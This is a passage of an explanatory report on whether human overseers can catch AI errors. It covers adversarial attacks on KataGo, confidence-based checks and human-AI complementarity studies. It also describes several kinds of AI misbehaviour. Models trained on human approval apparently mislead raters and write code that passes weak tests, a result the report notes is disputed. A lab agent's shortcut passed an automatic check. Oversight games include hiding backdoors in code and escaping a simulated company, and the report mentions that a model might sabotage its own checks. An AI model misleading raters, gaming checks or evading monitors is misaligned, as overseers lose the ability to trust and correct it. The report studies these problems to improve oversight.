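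In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself without human games. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people lack but can learn.

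Teaching of this kind would move an overseer up from the bottom row of the table above, because correct outputs would be less surprising. Four players are too few to show how well it would work for other people, and grandmasters are unusually well prepared to understand chess positions. Teaching could also make an overseer worse at catching errors. For example, a Go player who learned to judge rings from KataGo might stop being surprised when it ignored one under attack.

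### Checks before an override

An overseer who can't tell from the output alone whether it is an insight or an error can look for more evidence or choose a safer action. The table shows five such checks for a vehicle that the recogniser unexpectedly labels "enemy tank".

| Check | Example | Where it fails | With only seconds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Ask troops nearby what they can see | The other source relies on the same data | Possible only if the evidence is already on the screen |
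| A differently built model | Run a second recogniser trained on other images | Both models share a blind spot | Fast if it is already running |
| Testing a prediction | Check for the heat of a tank's engine | The result comes too late, or a truck would give the same result | Usually too slow |
| Delay | Watch the vehicle for longer | Nothing new arrives, or the chance to act passes | Often unavailable |
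| A reversible step | Send a drone closer and hold fire | Waiting does harm that nobody can reverse | Useful if a safe option exists |

Independent evidence is the strongest check when available, because the overseer can use it without understanding the model, as Petrov did with ground radar. But tracing where evidence comes from takes time, and an overseer can easily count one source twice, as when a second Patriot battery repeated the first one's mistake.

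Research on Go partly tests whether a second model can serve as a check on the first. Wang and colleagues played their attacker against two other superhuman programs without further training, and it won only 6% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those programs could have given some protection against an attack designed for KataGo. But the team's strong player learned the method and beat Leela Zero without a computer's help, and the vision transformer lost most games to an attacker trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the shared weakness comes from self-play training rather than network design.

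A second model may therefore need different experience more than a different design, as the earlier comparisons of image networks suggested. In a simpler attack, the attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early. After KataGo's final move, its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, but KataGo won only about 1% of those games. The attacker's network estimated the attacker's chances at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right. It had learned from games of this kind, so it could judge positions that KataGo's network couldn't. An army can't easily build such a model for conditions that nobody has foreseen.

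Testing a prediction helps only if the result comes in time to prevent the damage. KataGo's estimate implies that the ring will survive, but waiting to see would usually reveal the error too late to respond. A Go player could instead ask KataGo for the moves that would save the ring if the opponent attacked immediately, and check them on the board. This kind of test suits problems where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

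Delay helps if more thinking or new information would change the answer. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after examining 1,600 positions. When it examined 500,000, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten. They also took five harder positions, from games in which KataGo had already examined a million positions per move, and in these it failed to find a correct move even after examining a billion. A model given extra time can repeat the same mistake after more calculation, and the overseer's doubts may also remain, as the commentators' did in AlphaGo's second game.

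A reversible step is attractive because the overseer doesn't have to decide who is right. Go players can't take back a move, but a player who is far ahead can play an extra defensive move and still be ahead. An older, weaker version of KataGo seems to have benefited from this. The team's strong player noticed that it made many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, and some happened to save groups it had misjudged. The attacker won fewer games against it but still won some.

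Small precautions use up a lot of resources when overseers take them too often. If 41% of outputs are surprising, an army that sends a drone to inspect each one will soon run out of drones. In air defence, there may be no reversible option, because holding fire against a real missile can be as final as firing at a friendly aircraft. An operator with 25 seconds to decide can use only checks prepared beforehand.

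### Committing in advance to follow the model

People who can't tell insights from errors might do better not to try. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that in some situations people should commit in advance to follow the AI. He says people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow advice least when it would help most. When a hard case seems easy, a correct answer that contradicts the person's own looks obviously wrong.

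Himmelreich compares the commitment to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He also argues that if decision makers don't bind themselves, third parties may do it for them. For example, a hospital might remove a doctor's power to override a diagnostic system.

The records of bail judges and sales planners on ordinary cases give some support to the argument for never overriding an AI's output, but that policy would also have prevented the overrides that helped.

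A larger problem is that a commitment to follow a model depends on knowing that no shift has occurred. In the earlier example, following the vehicle recogniser without question would help slightly in summer but do much more harm in snow, unless the snow impaired the overseer too. Whoever makes the commitment therefore has to know whether conditions have changed and how well people cope with the change.

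The KataGo games are a counterexample to a general rule of deference. The ring was as easy to save as it looked, yet a person who had promised to follow the stronger player would have watched KataGo lose. Himmelreich's claim concerns cases that seem easier than they are, but an overseer can't tell from the feeling of ease whether a particular case is one of them.

Circe had told Odysseus when the danger would begin and end, and his crew untied him once they had passed the Sirens. A commitment to follow a model could also end under conditions that don't depend on how the overseer feels about a particular output. For example, an army might follow the recogniser's labels over bare ground, but suspend that rule when snow falls or when recent labelled samples show an error rate above 7%, the level at which the overseer in the earlier example begins to help.

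*The Human Oversight Fallacy* takes a less radical position than Himmelreich. It argues that oversight is a necessary safeguard but could become an illusion of control, and proposes building it into an organisation's structure instead of relying on people to approve outputs as they arrive. Rules for suspending a commitment would be one way to do this, but they would still miss changes that nobody measures, such as a new kind of decoy that appears on bare ground in July.

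## Judging how the safeguard changes as AI grows more capable

Any rule about when to follow a model has to change when the model does. An overseer who helps with this year's vehicle recogniser may be useless or even harmful with next year's, even if the overseer is as skilled as before.

### How a better model can weaken oversight

Oversight can lose value because the model makes fewer errors that a person could correct, because the remaining errors are harder to recognise, or because people who hand over the work lose the skill to judge it. The first change is an improvement, but it can lead to the other two.

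Suppose a recogniser mislabels 100 of 1,000 vehicles, and its overseer notices and corrects 60 of those errors. Training a new version on these corrections removes 50 of the 60 errors, but only 4 of the 40 that the overseer missed. The new version makes 46 errors, of which the overseer corrects 10. The correction rate has fallen from 60% to 22%, although the overseer is as skilled as before. If the overseer also wrongly changes 2% of correct labels, oversight reduces the old version's errors from 100 to 58 but raises the new version's from 46 to 55.

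On these invented figures, an army would do better without the overseer, at least in familiar conditions. But if the army removed the overseer and snow then brought back the kind of error that the overseer could recognise, nobody would catch it.

### How many errors people could still correct

Two 2026 studies measured how often people are right when a current model is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied distorted photographs, assembled 1,886 questions on general knowledge, checkable facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. More than 420 crowdworkers answered the same questions without help.

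*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the larger study, by Sander Shi, Miranda Christ and colleagues (October 2026), uses 3,957 items that are closer to the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements, and the most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer. The table compares the people with Anthropic's model Sonnet.

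| | Xu and colleagues, 952 test questions | Shi and colleagues, all items |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People's accuracy | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| People right, model wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Model right, people wrong | about 28% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy if someone always picked the right answer when either had it | about 78% | 78.0% |

People could have corrected about 29% of the model's errors in the earlier study and 37% in the later one, but nobody knows in advance which answer to pick. Xu and colleagues used the confidence of the model and the people to choose between their answers. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, or about four questions, and the study was too small to distinguish this gain from chance. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result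 was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources alone.

The best argument for keeping people is that their errors overlap less with a model's than a second model's errors do. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap with a correlation, φ (phi), where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, as with κ. It was 0.41 between people and a model, but 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A perfect referee choosing between a person's answer and a model's would have been right 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 75% when choosing between the two models' answers. This agrees with the earlier finding that image networks share more errors with one another than with people.

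### Why these results are not a trend

The share of items on which only people were right was 8.9% in the May study and 12.7% in the October study. This difference doesn't show that people are becoming more useful, because the studies used different models, tasks and raters. Shi and colleagues also chose collections of questions on which a screening model scored below 70%, because two sources can't improve on each other if one is nearly perfect. That choice partly explains why so many errors were left for people to correct.

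Xu and colleagues left a set of factual questions out of their comparison because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of them correctly, compared with 81.7% for people. People could have corrected the model on at most 1.7% of those questions. On at least 16.6% of them, the model was right and people were wrong.

Most of the questions were not chosen to differ from the models' training data. Many came from public collections, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5-mini may have seen them in training. The raters were crowdworkers, and specialists might have corrected more errors on the scientific questions. Rishub Jain helped lead both studies, so they are less independent than they look.

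To measure how the safeguard changes as AI grows more capable, researchers would have to test similar people on the same questions with each successive generation of the model. They would also have to keep the questions that newer models rarely get wrong, because dropping them would hide the decline in errors that people could correct.

### What happens when people see the model's answer

In practice, an overseer usually sees the model's output before judging it. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The figures for questions the model got right are derived from the researchers' other results.

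| Help given to people | Right when the model is wrong | Right when the model is right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 36.7% | about 76% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet's possible answers | 20.6% | about 84% | 61.7% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 36.2% | about 78% | 62.5% |
| Task divided by Gemini | 21.8% | about 89% | 64.5% |

People with Gemini's help were more accurate overall but corrected far fewer of its errors. If these rates stayed the same in all conditions, Gemini's help would raise people's accuracy only while Gemini was wrong on less than about 44% of questions, and Sonnet's suggestions only while Sonnet was wrong on less than about 31%. Above those limits the help would do harm, like the fuller displays of advice described earlier.

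Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups of raters and did not establish that the help caused the differences. But other results point the same way. On questions about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than chance. Raters also recognised fewer unsafe plans with either kind of help (81% and 85%) than without it (90%).

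Overseers will also miss an unfamiliar danger if they check only what a model flags and the model doesn't flag it. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into parts and pass the uncertain parts to people. This helped with long documents but not at all with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model wrote questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

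*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a narrower task, checking 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The checking model searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid judgements that agreed. The model was right on 87.7% of sentences and the raters' majority verdict on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the model was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

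People were 91.3% accurate when they could also see the web searches and quotations the model had found, but not its verdict. This help made them more accurate on sentences the model had judged correctly and no less accurate on the others. When they also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they did significantly worse on sentences it had judged wrongly.

The method worked because the model's confidence predicted its errors well. But on the deception questions in Xu and colleagues' study, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% limit using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

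The practice raters got from checking many sentences themselves probably explains some of the improvement too. In a later round, people working alone were right on 82.7% of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation that sends people only the 280 doubtful sentences gives them about a seventh of that practice, although they may learn more from those sentences.

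### When a weaker overseer checks a stronger system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, kept the task fixed and varied the model, which the two studies of people did not do. Their overseers were also AI models. They measured skill with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' scores predicts who will win. If the stronger side leads by *D* points, the weaker side's chance of winning is

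*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

The researchers estimated each model's general ability from public votes on a website where people compare models' answers. They also scored each model separately on how well it played overseer and opponent in four games. At a lead of 400 points, the weaker side wins one game in 11. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the opponent leads by 400 points in general ability.

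| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find a hidden saboteur | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot deliberately hidden faults in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The estimates cover chains of supervision, in which a trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If the system leads the first overseer by 400 points and the task favours neither side, a direct check succeeds 9% of the time. With one model in between, each check covers 200 points and succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the task instead favours the overseer by 400 points, a direct check succeeds 50% of the time, a chain of two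 checks 58% and a chain of four 52%. Adding steps therefore helps only if the task already favours the overseer, and too many steps reduce the gain.

We can't infer much from these estimates about how often people would succeed. In the debates and the simulated escapes, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents gained almost nothing. Human overseers can't be replaced with more capable versions every few months, so they would not get that benefit. When the task was to hide faults in programs, though, stronger models did better mainly because more of their faulty programs worked as intended, not because they hid the faults better. Engels and colleagues say a person would often find such faults obvious. The opponents were also trying to beat the overseer, whereas a recogniser that fails in snow isn't trying to hide anything.

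### Whether training on human approval hides errors

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to give answers that score well. If people approve of convincing mistakes, the training can reward those mistakes.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long text was correct, after reading the model's choice and its argument. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The training made people approve more answers but barely made the answers more accurate. In one version of the reading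 task, people accepted 65.1% of the model's wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%. On programs, the rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 18.3 percentage points.

Participants reported that the trained models invented evidence or quoted it selectively. The programming model also learned to write faulty programs that passed the students' own tests. The researchers had based its reward on only the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how students check code.

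This result is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the finding by making the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but dispute whether this experiment shows it happening. One failed replication doesn't rule out the effect, but the large increases that Wen and colleagues report are not a safe basis for estimating its size. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and the judges had limited time.

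The correction rate can fall even if training never makes a model more persuasive, as it did in the vehicle example at the start of this section.

### Supervising agents on long tasks

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one task, so its overseer has far more to check than a single answer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a July report for the research institute Data & Society, describes five cooperating agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Reading them at a normal speed would take about half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer.

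Checking only the final answer is quicker but can miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory testing agents on fruit fly data. One agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance that fly was close to average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the mistake when they examined how the agent had worked. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have produced a wrong answer, so a correct result on familiar data was poor evidence that the agent could handle new data.

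Agents often ask for permission before important actions, but people can get used to saying yes. Passi and Singh argue that this can make reliable agents harder to oversee. Their evidence comes from fieldwork, so it shows how errors get through but not how often people approve requests by habit.

The threshold model used earlier suggests how strong the habit could become. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, so its overseer sees about one harmful request a month. An overseer who tries to make as few mistakes as possible would approve 99% of the harmful requests. If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the overseer should be much stricter and would miss 16%. But they would have to question about eight harmless requests every day, and many people would stop bothering.

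Well-chosen signs can make the job easier. The laboratory's lead researcher checked one analysis of walking flies by plotting the movement of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, he could see within seconds that something was wrong. He also pointed out an error that this plot would miss. Some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame while the plot still looks normal. Such signs work for failures that an expert has anticipated, but an agent that chooses a new method for each task can fail in ways that no expert has anticipated.

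Passi and Singh therefore recommend limiting what an agent can do before it starts, for example by restricting its access to files. Such a limit doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, but someone still has to foresee which actions could do harm.

### What people may continue to know better

Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved even if AI judges better overall. A model that is better on average may still do unexpectedly badly on some problems, and people may be harder to fool. People also decide what they want, and their values change, so a model probably can't work out what they want in a completely new situation without asking them. A capable model might also deliberately sabotage its own checks. Their fact-checking experiments did not test these arguments.

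There is some evidence that people still have an advantage in detecting deception. Xu and colleagues report that people were better at noticing social manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at technical threats. But people beat the model on only one of the study's three sets of deception questions, by 83.3% to 81.7%.

The argument about values is stronger when the question is what people want than when it is whether an output meets a standard they have already set. In Shi and colleagues' study, the model was often right and people wrong on questions about bias and fairness. Having the authority to decide whether to spare a captured vehicle doesn't make a commander better at recognising one.

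Overseers who know about recent events, such as an ally's capture of enemy tanks, have an advantage over a model that can't receive new information. Some of this advantage will disappear as developers connect models to more sources. Jain and colleagues' checking model could already search the web. People will keep an advantage where they know things that nobody has recorded, or that an organisation has recorded but not given to the model.

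Overseers' knowledge of local conditions may be most useful before the model is used. A commander who knows that allied crews are driving captured tanks along a road can decide not to use the recogniser there. An operator approving the hundredth label of the day may also know about the tanks, but has to remember them when one appears.

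## Testing the human safeguard before relying on it

Before a war, an army can test whether its operators will remember the captured tanks when one appears on the screen. It can mix images of captured tanks into an ordinary day's work and count how many of the recogniser's wrong labels the operators correct. The same method works for snow, decoys and any other change somebody has thought of, and it tests the person and the model together.

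### How to run a joint test

Testers start by writing a list of the specific conditions in which they expect the overseer to catch errors, because "unfamiliar conditions" is too vague to test. For the vehicle recogniser, the list might include fresh snow, fog, tanks under sheet-metal sheds, captured vehicles and a supply road with little enemy traffic.

They then run the actual model on cases with known answers from each condition and keep the outputs it gets wrong. Made-up errors are a poor substitute. An operator will easily reject a bus that a tester has labelled "enemy tank", but the model's own mistakes may be snow-covered trucks that look like tanks to people too. The failures should include tanks that the model missed.

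The testers mix the failures into ordinary work that includes many correct outputs from both familiar and shifted conditions. Neither the operators nor their immediate supervisors know which cases are planted. Work arrives at the pace expected in the field, on the screens used there, both early and late in a shift. Some operators judge the same cases without the model, to help show whether poor results come from the conditions or from the model's influence.

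The testers calculate the correction rate, false override rate and response time separately for familiar and shifted cases, because results from thousands of summer images could otherwise hide a failure on snowy ones. They count a correction that comes too late to matter as a miss.

Planting failures also changes the correction rate that testers are trying to measure, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. In the threshold model used earlier, the overseer catches 32% of errors when 5% of outputs are wrong, but only 10% when 1% are. If planted failures raise the error rate from 1% to 5%, the measured correction rate could be about three times the rate in service. To narrow this gap, testers can plant failures sparingly, which makes the test longer, or the army can keep planting them in service.

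### What airports have learned from planting threats

Many airports continuously test their security officers with threat image projection, software that inserts prerecorded X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how airports use it to measure how well officers detect threats. It also gives officers regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are rare.

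Some laboratory evidence supports planting images of bombs for officers to find. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searches with many targets and full feedback. Nobody can directly measure how much planted images help officers find real bombs, because real bombs are too rare.

Images planted to test overseers have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that some planted X-ray images look artificial, which could undermine the method. An officer who learns to recognise signs of editing could score well on the test and still miss a real bomb. The same problem could arise if testers add snow to summer photographs of tanks.

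Scores for individual officers also need care. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining enough results for a statistical analysis and using a large library of images that represents the items officers must find. It also recommends accounting for difficulty, such as the angle of the object and the clutter in the bag. Without that adjustment, an operator who happened to get tanks in the open would look better than a colleague who got tanks half buried in snow.

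Planted threats are riskier to use with weapon crews than with airport security officers, because an operator who approves a fictional target could launch a real missile, while an officer who flags a fictional bomb loses only a few seconds. Weapon crews therefore have to take these tests on a simulator or with the launchers disconnected. Crews who see many planted threats might also dismiss a real warning as another test. Airports reduce that risk by telling officers that a threat was fictional only after they have responded.

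### How nurses did with good and bad predictions

A group at Ohio State University has tested people and AI together since 2020. In its largest study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if they were monitoring the patients remotely. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details, according to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its annotations of relevant data, both, or neither.

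*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) compares participants' performance with and without an AI's predictions. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and did well if they were more concerned about patients who had emergencies than about the others.

| AI's predictions | Performance compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Most correct | 53% to 67% better |
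| Most misleading | 96% to 120% worse |

The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own. But when these cases came with misleading predictions, participants consistently rated emergencies as non-emergencies and vice versa. The annotations made little difference when participants also saw a prediction, even if the annotated data did not support that prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away".

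An average score could have hidden this. Suppose good predictions improve performance by 60% and misleading ones worsen it by 108%, the midpoints of the ranges in the table. If 5% of predictions are misleading, the average gain is about 52%, and a hospital would probably buy the tool. If a change in the patients or the equipment makes 40% of predictions misleading, participants do about 7% worse on average than they would without the tool. The tool does more harm than good when more than about 36% of predictions are misleading.

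Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether professionals are better at resisting bad predictions. Morey and colleagues say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The misleading predictions did not necessarily involve out-of-distribution patients, so the study shows how people respond to bad predictions in general.

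### How many planted failures a test needs

If an overseer corrects a share *c* of a model's errors, the chance of correcting *n* planted errors in a row is *c*ⁿ. An overseer with a true correction rate of 80% would correct 13 in a row 5.5% of the time and 14 in a row 4.4% of the time. Correcting 14 planted errors without a miss is therefore enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at least 80%. Claiming at least 95% takes 59 errors without a miss.

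Testers can allow some misses if they plant more failures. The last column of the table shows how often an overseer who really corrects 90% of errors would pass the test for an 80% correction rate.

| Misses allowed | Failures needed to claim at least 80% | Failures needed to claim at least 95% | Chance that a 90% overseer passes the 80% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 59 | 23% |
| 1 | 22 | 93 | 34% |
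| 2 | 30 | 124 | 41% |

A test with fourteen failures takes little effort to run, but more than three quarters of these good overseers would fail it. Testers also have to decide in advance how many misses to allow. If they keep adding cases until the overseer passes, they can no longer claim 95% confidence.

Testing to a high standard takes a lot of time. If testers plant one failure in every 100 images, 59 failures require 5,900 images. At 30 seconds each, that is about 49 hours of work per condition, and five conditions would take one operator about six weeks. An army can share the cases among several operators, but the test then measures only the group's average. If half the operators catch every failure and half catch 60%, the average is 80%.

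Testers need a separate sample to measure the false override rate, which is how often overseers wrongly change correct outputs. When a model is wrong 5% of the time, an overseer who corrects 80% of its errors improves accuracy only if they wrongly change fewer than 4.2% of its correct outputs. Testers can show this with 95% confidence if the overseer makes no false overrides on 70 correct outputs. They need a new sample for unfamiliar conditions such as snow, where operators may become more suspicious of every output.

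### Shifts that nobody thought to test

These calculations treat the planted failures as a random sample of the failures that the overseer will face. Fourteen corrections in snow are therefore no evidence of how the overseer will perform in sandstorms. Even "snow" can be too broad, since testers who photographed only fresh snow at noon have not tested a thaw at dusk. Testers cannot sample failures from a shift that nobody has listed, so planting more failures does not cover it.

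A separate team can make a test more like a real surprise by inventing a shift in conditions and keeping it secret from the operators, their trainers and the developers. An army would have more reason to trust a crew that coped with several such surprises than one that had practised every condition in the test. But the team can only use shifts it can imagine, and each shift can surprise a given crew only once.

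Morey and colleagues warn that every test misses some weaknesses and that a fix can introduce new ones, so a system may still be unsafe after developers fix the failures a test reveals. They prefer to use testing to help people recognise and recover from failures. If developers do fix the model, testers need new cases, because the old ones show only whether the fix worked on the failures that prompted it. For example, Tseng and colleagues' attackers beat the repaired versions of KataGo with close variations of the original attack.

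### What to do when overseers fail the test

How the army should fix the problem depends on why overseers missed the errors, so testers should record what the overseers looked at, what they concluded and when they acted.

If operators pass the test over bare ground but fail it in snow, the army can narrow the conditions of use by switching the recogniser off when snow falls. This is usually the simplest remedy, but somebody has to notice when the permitted conditions end.

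The system can stop or default to a safe action, such as holding fire unless the operator confirms a target, so that inattention no longer leads to a strike. This works on a supply road, where missing a truck does little harm, but not against an incoming missile.

Operators who reach the right answer too late, or approve targets without looking, may do better with fewer decisions per hour. Testers can repeat the test at several speeds to find one that works. More time is unlikely to help operators who trust the label completely.

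Operators who suspect an error but cannot confirm it need an independent source of information, such as a list of friendly vehicles in the area. How the screen presents this information matters, since the nurses' annotations had little effect beside a prominent prediction. The army could show operators the evidence first and the model's label only after they have made their own judgement.

Each change creates a new combination of person and model, which needs its own test. If overseers still fail, the army should stop counting them as a safeguard and ask whether it would use the recogniser with nobody watching.

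### What the rules require

Some rules already support measuring people in this way. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* explains that the United Kingdom regulates the use of planted threat images in cabin baggage screening. QinetiQ, a British defence company, supplies the images. The main rules on autonomous weapons and high-risk AI do not go as far.

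The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires trained operators, controls they can readily understand, and realistic testing against enemies who adapt. A weapon may need a new senior review if its intended environment, targets or enemy countermeasures change substantially from those already approved, which comes close to a rule on distribution shift. But the directive does not require testers to plant errors or show that operators correct a certain share of them, so a weapon could meet its requirements without anyone knowing how often its operators correct errors.

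The directive may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the update. The memorandum calls for AI systems that are robust, meaning they keep up their performance even outside the intended operating conditions. It also calls for them to be controllable, meaning people can monitor them and take corrective action, but it does not address how often people succeed. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should also cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, which could bring that software under the directive's testing rules.

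Existing guidance doesn't guarantee even basic monitoring. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project in service. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this.

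Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, other than purely military ones, so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must confirm a match. These provisions give people the means to catch errors, but Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether people actually catch them. Morey and colleagues similarly criticize it for stopping short of examining how AI shapes people's decisions.

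The UN General Assembly voted in October 2026 by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. According to TV3's *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti*, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which needs consensus among its 128 members, so a single country can prevent an agreement. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations at the November conference in Geneva.

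Seven countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The experts' draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that sets no standard for how often a person must catch an error. Unless the members add one, a state could comply by putting an operator at the console without testing what that operator would notice.
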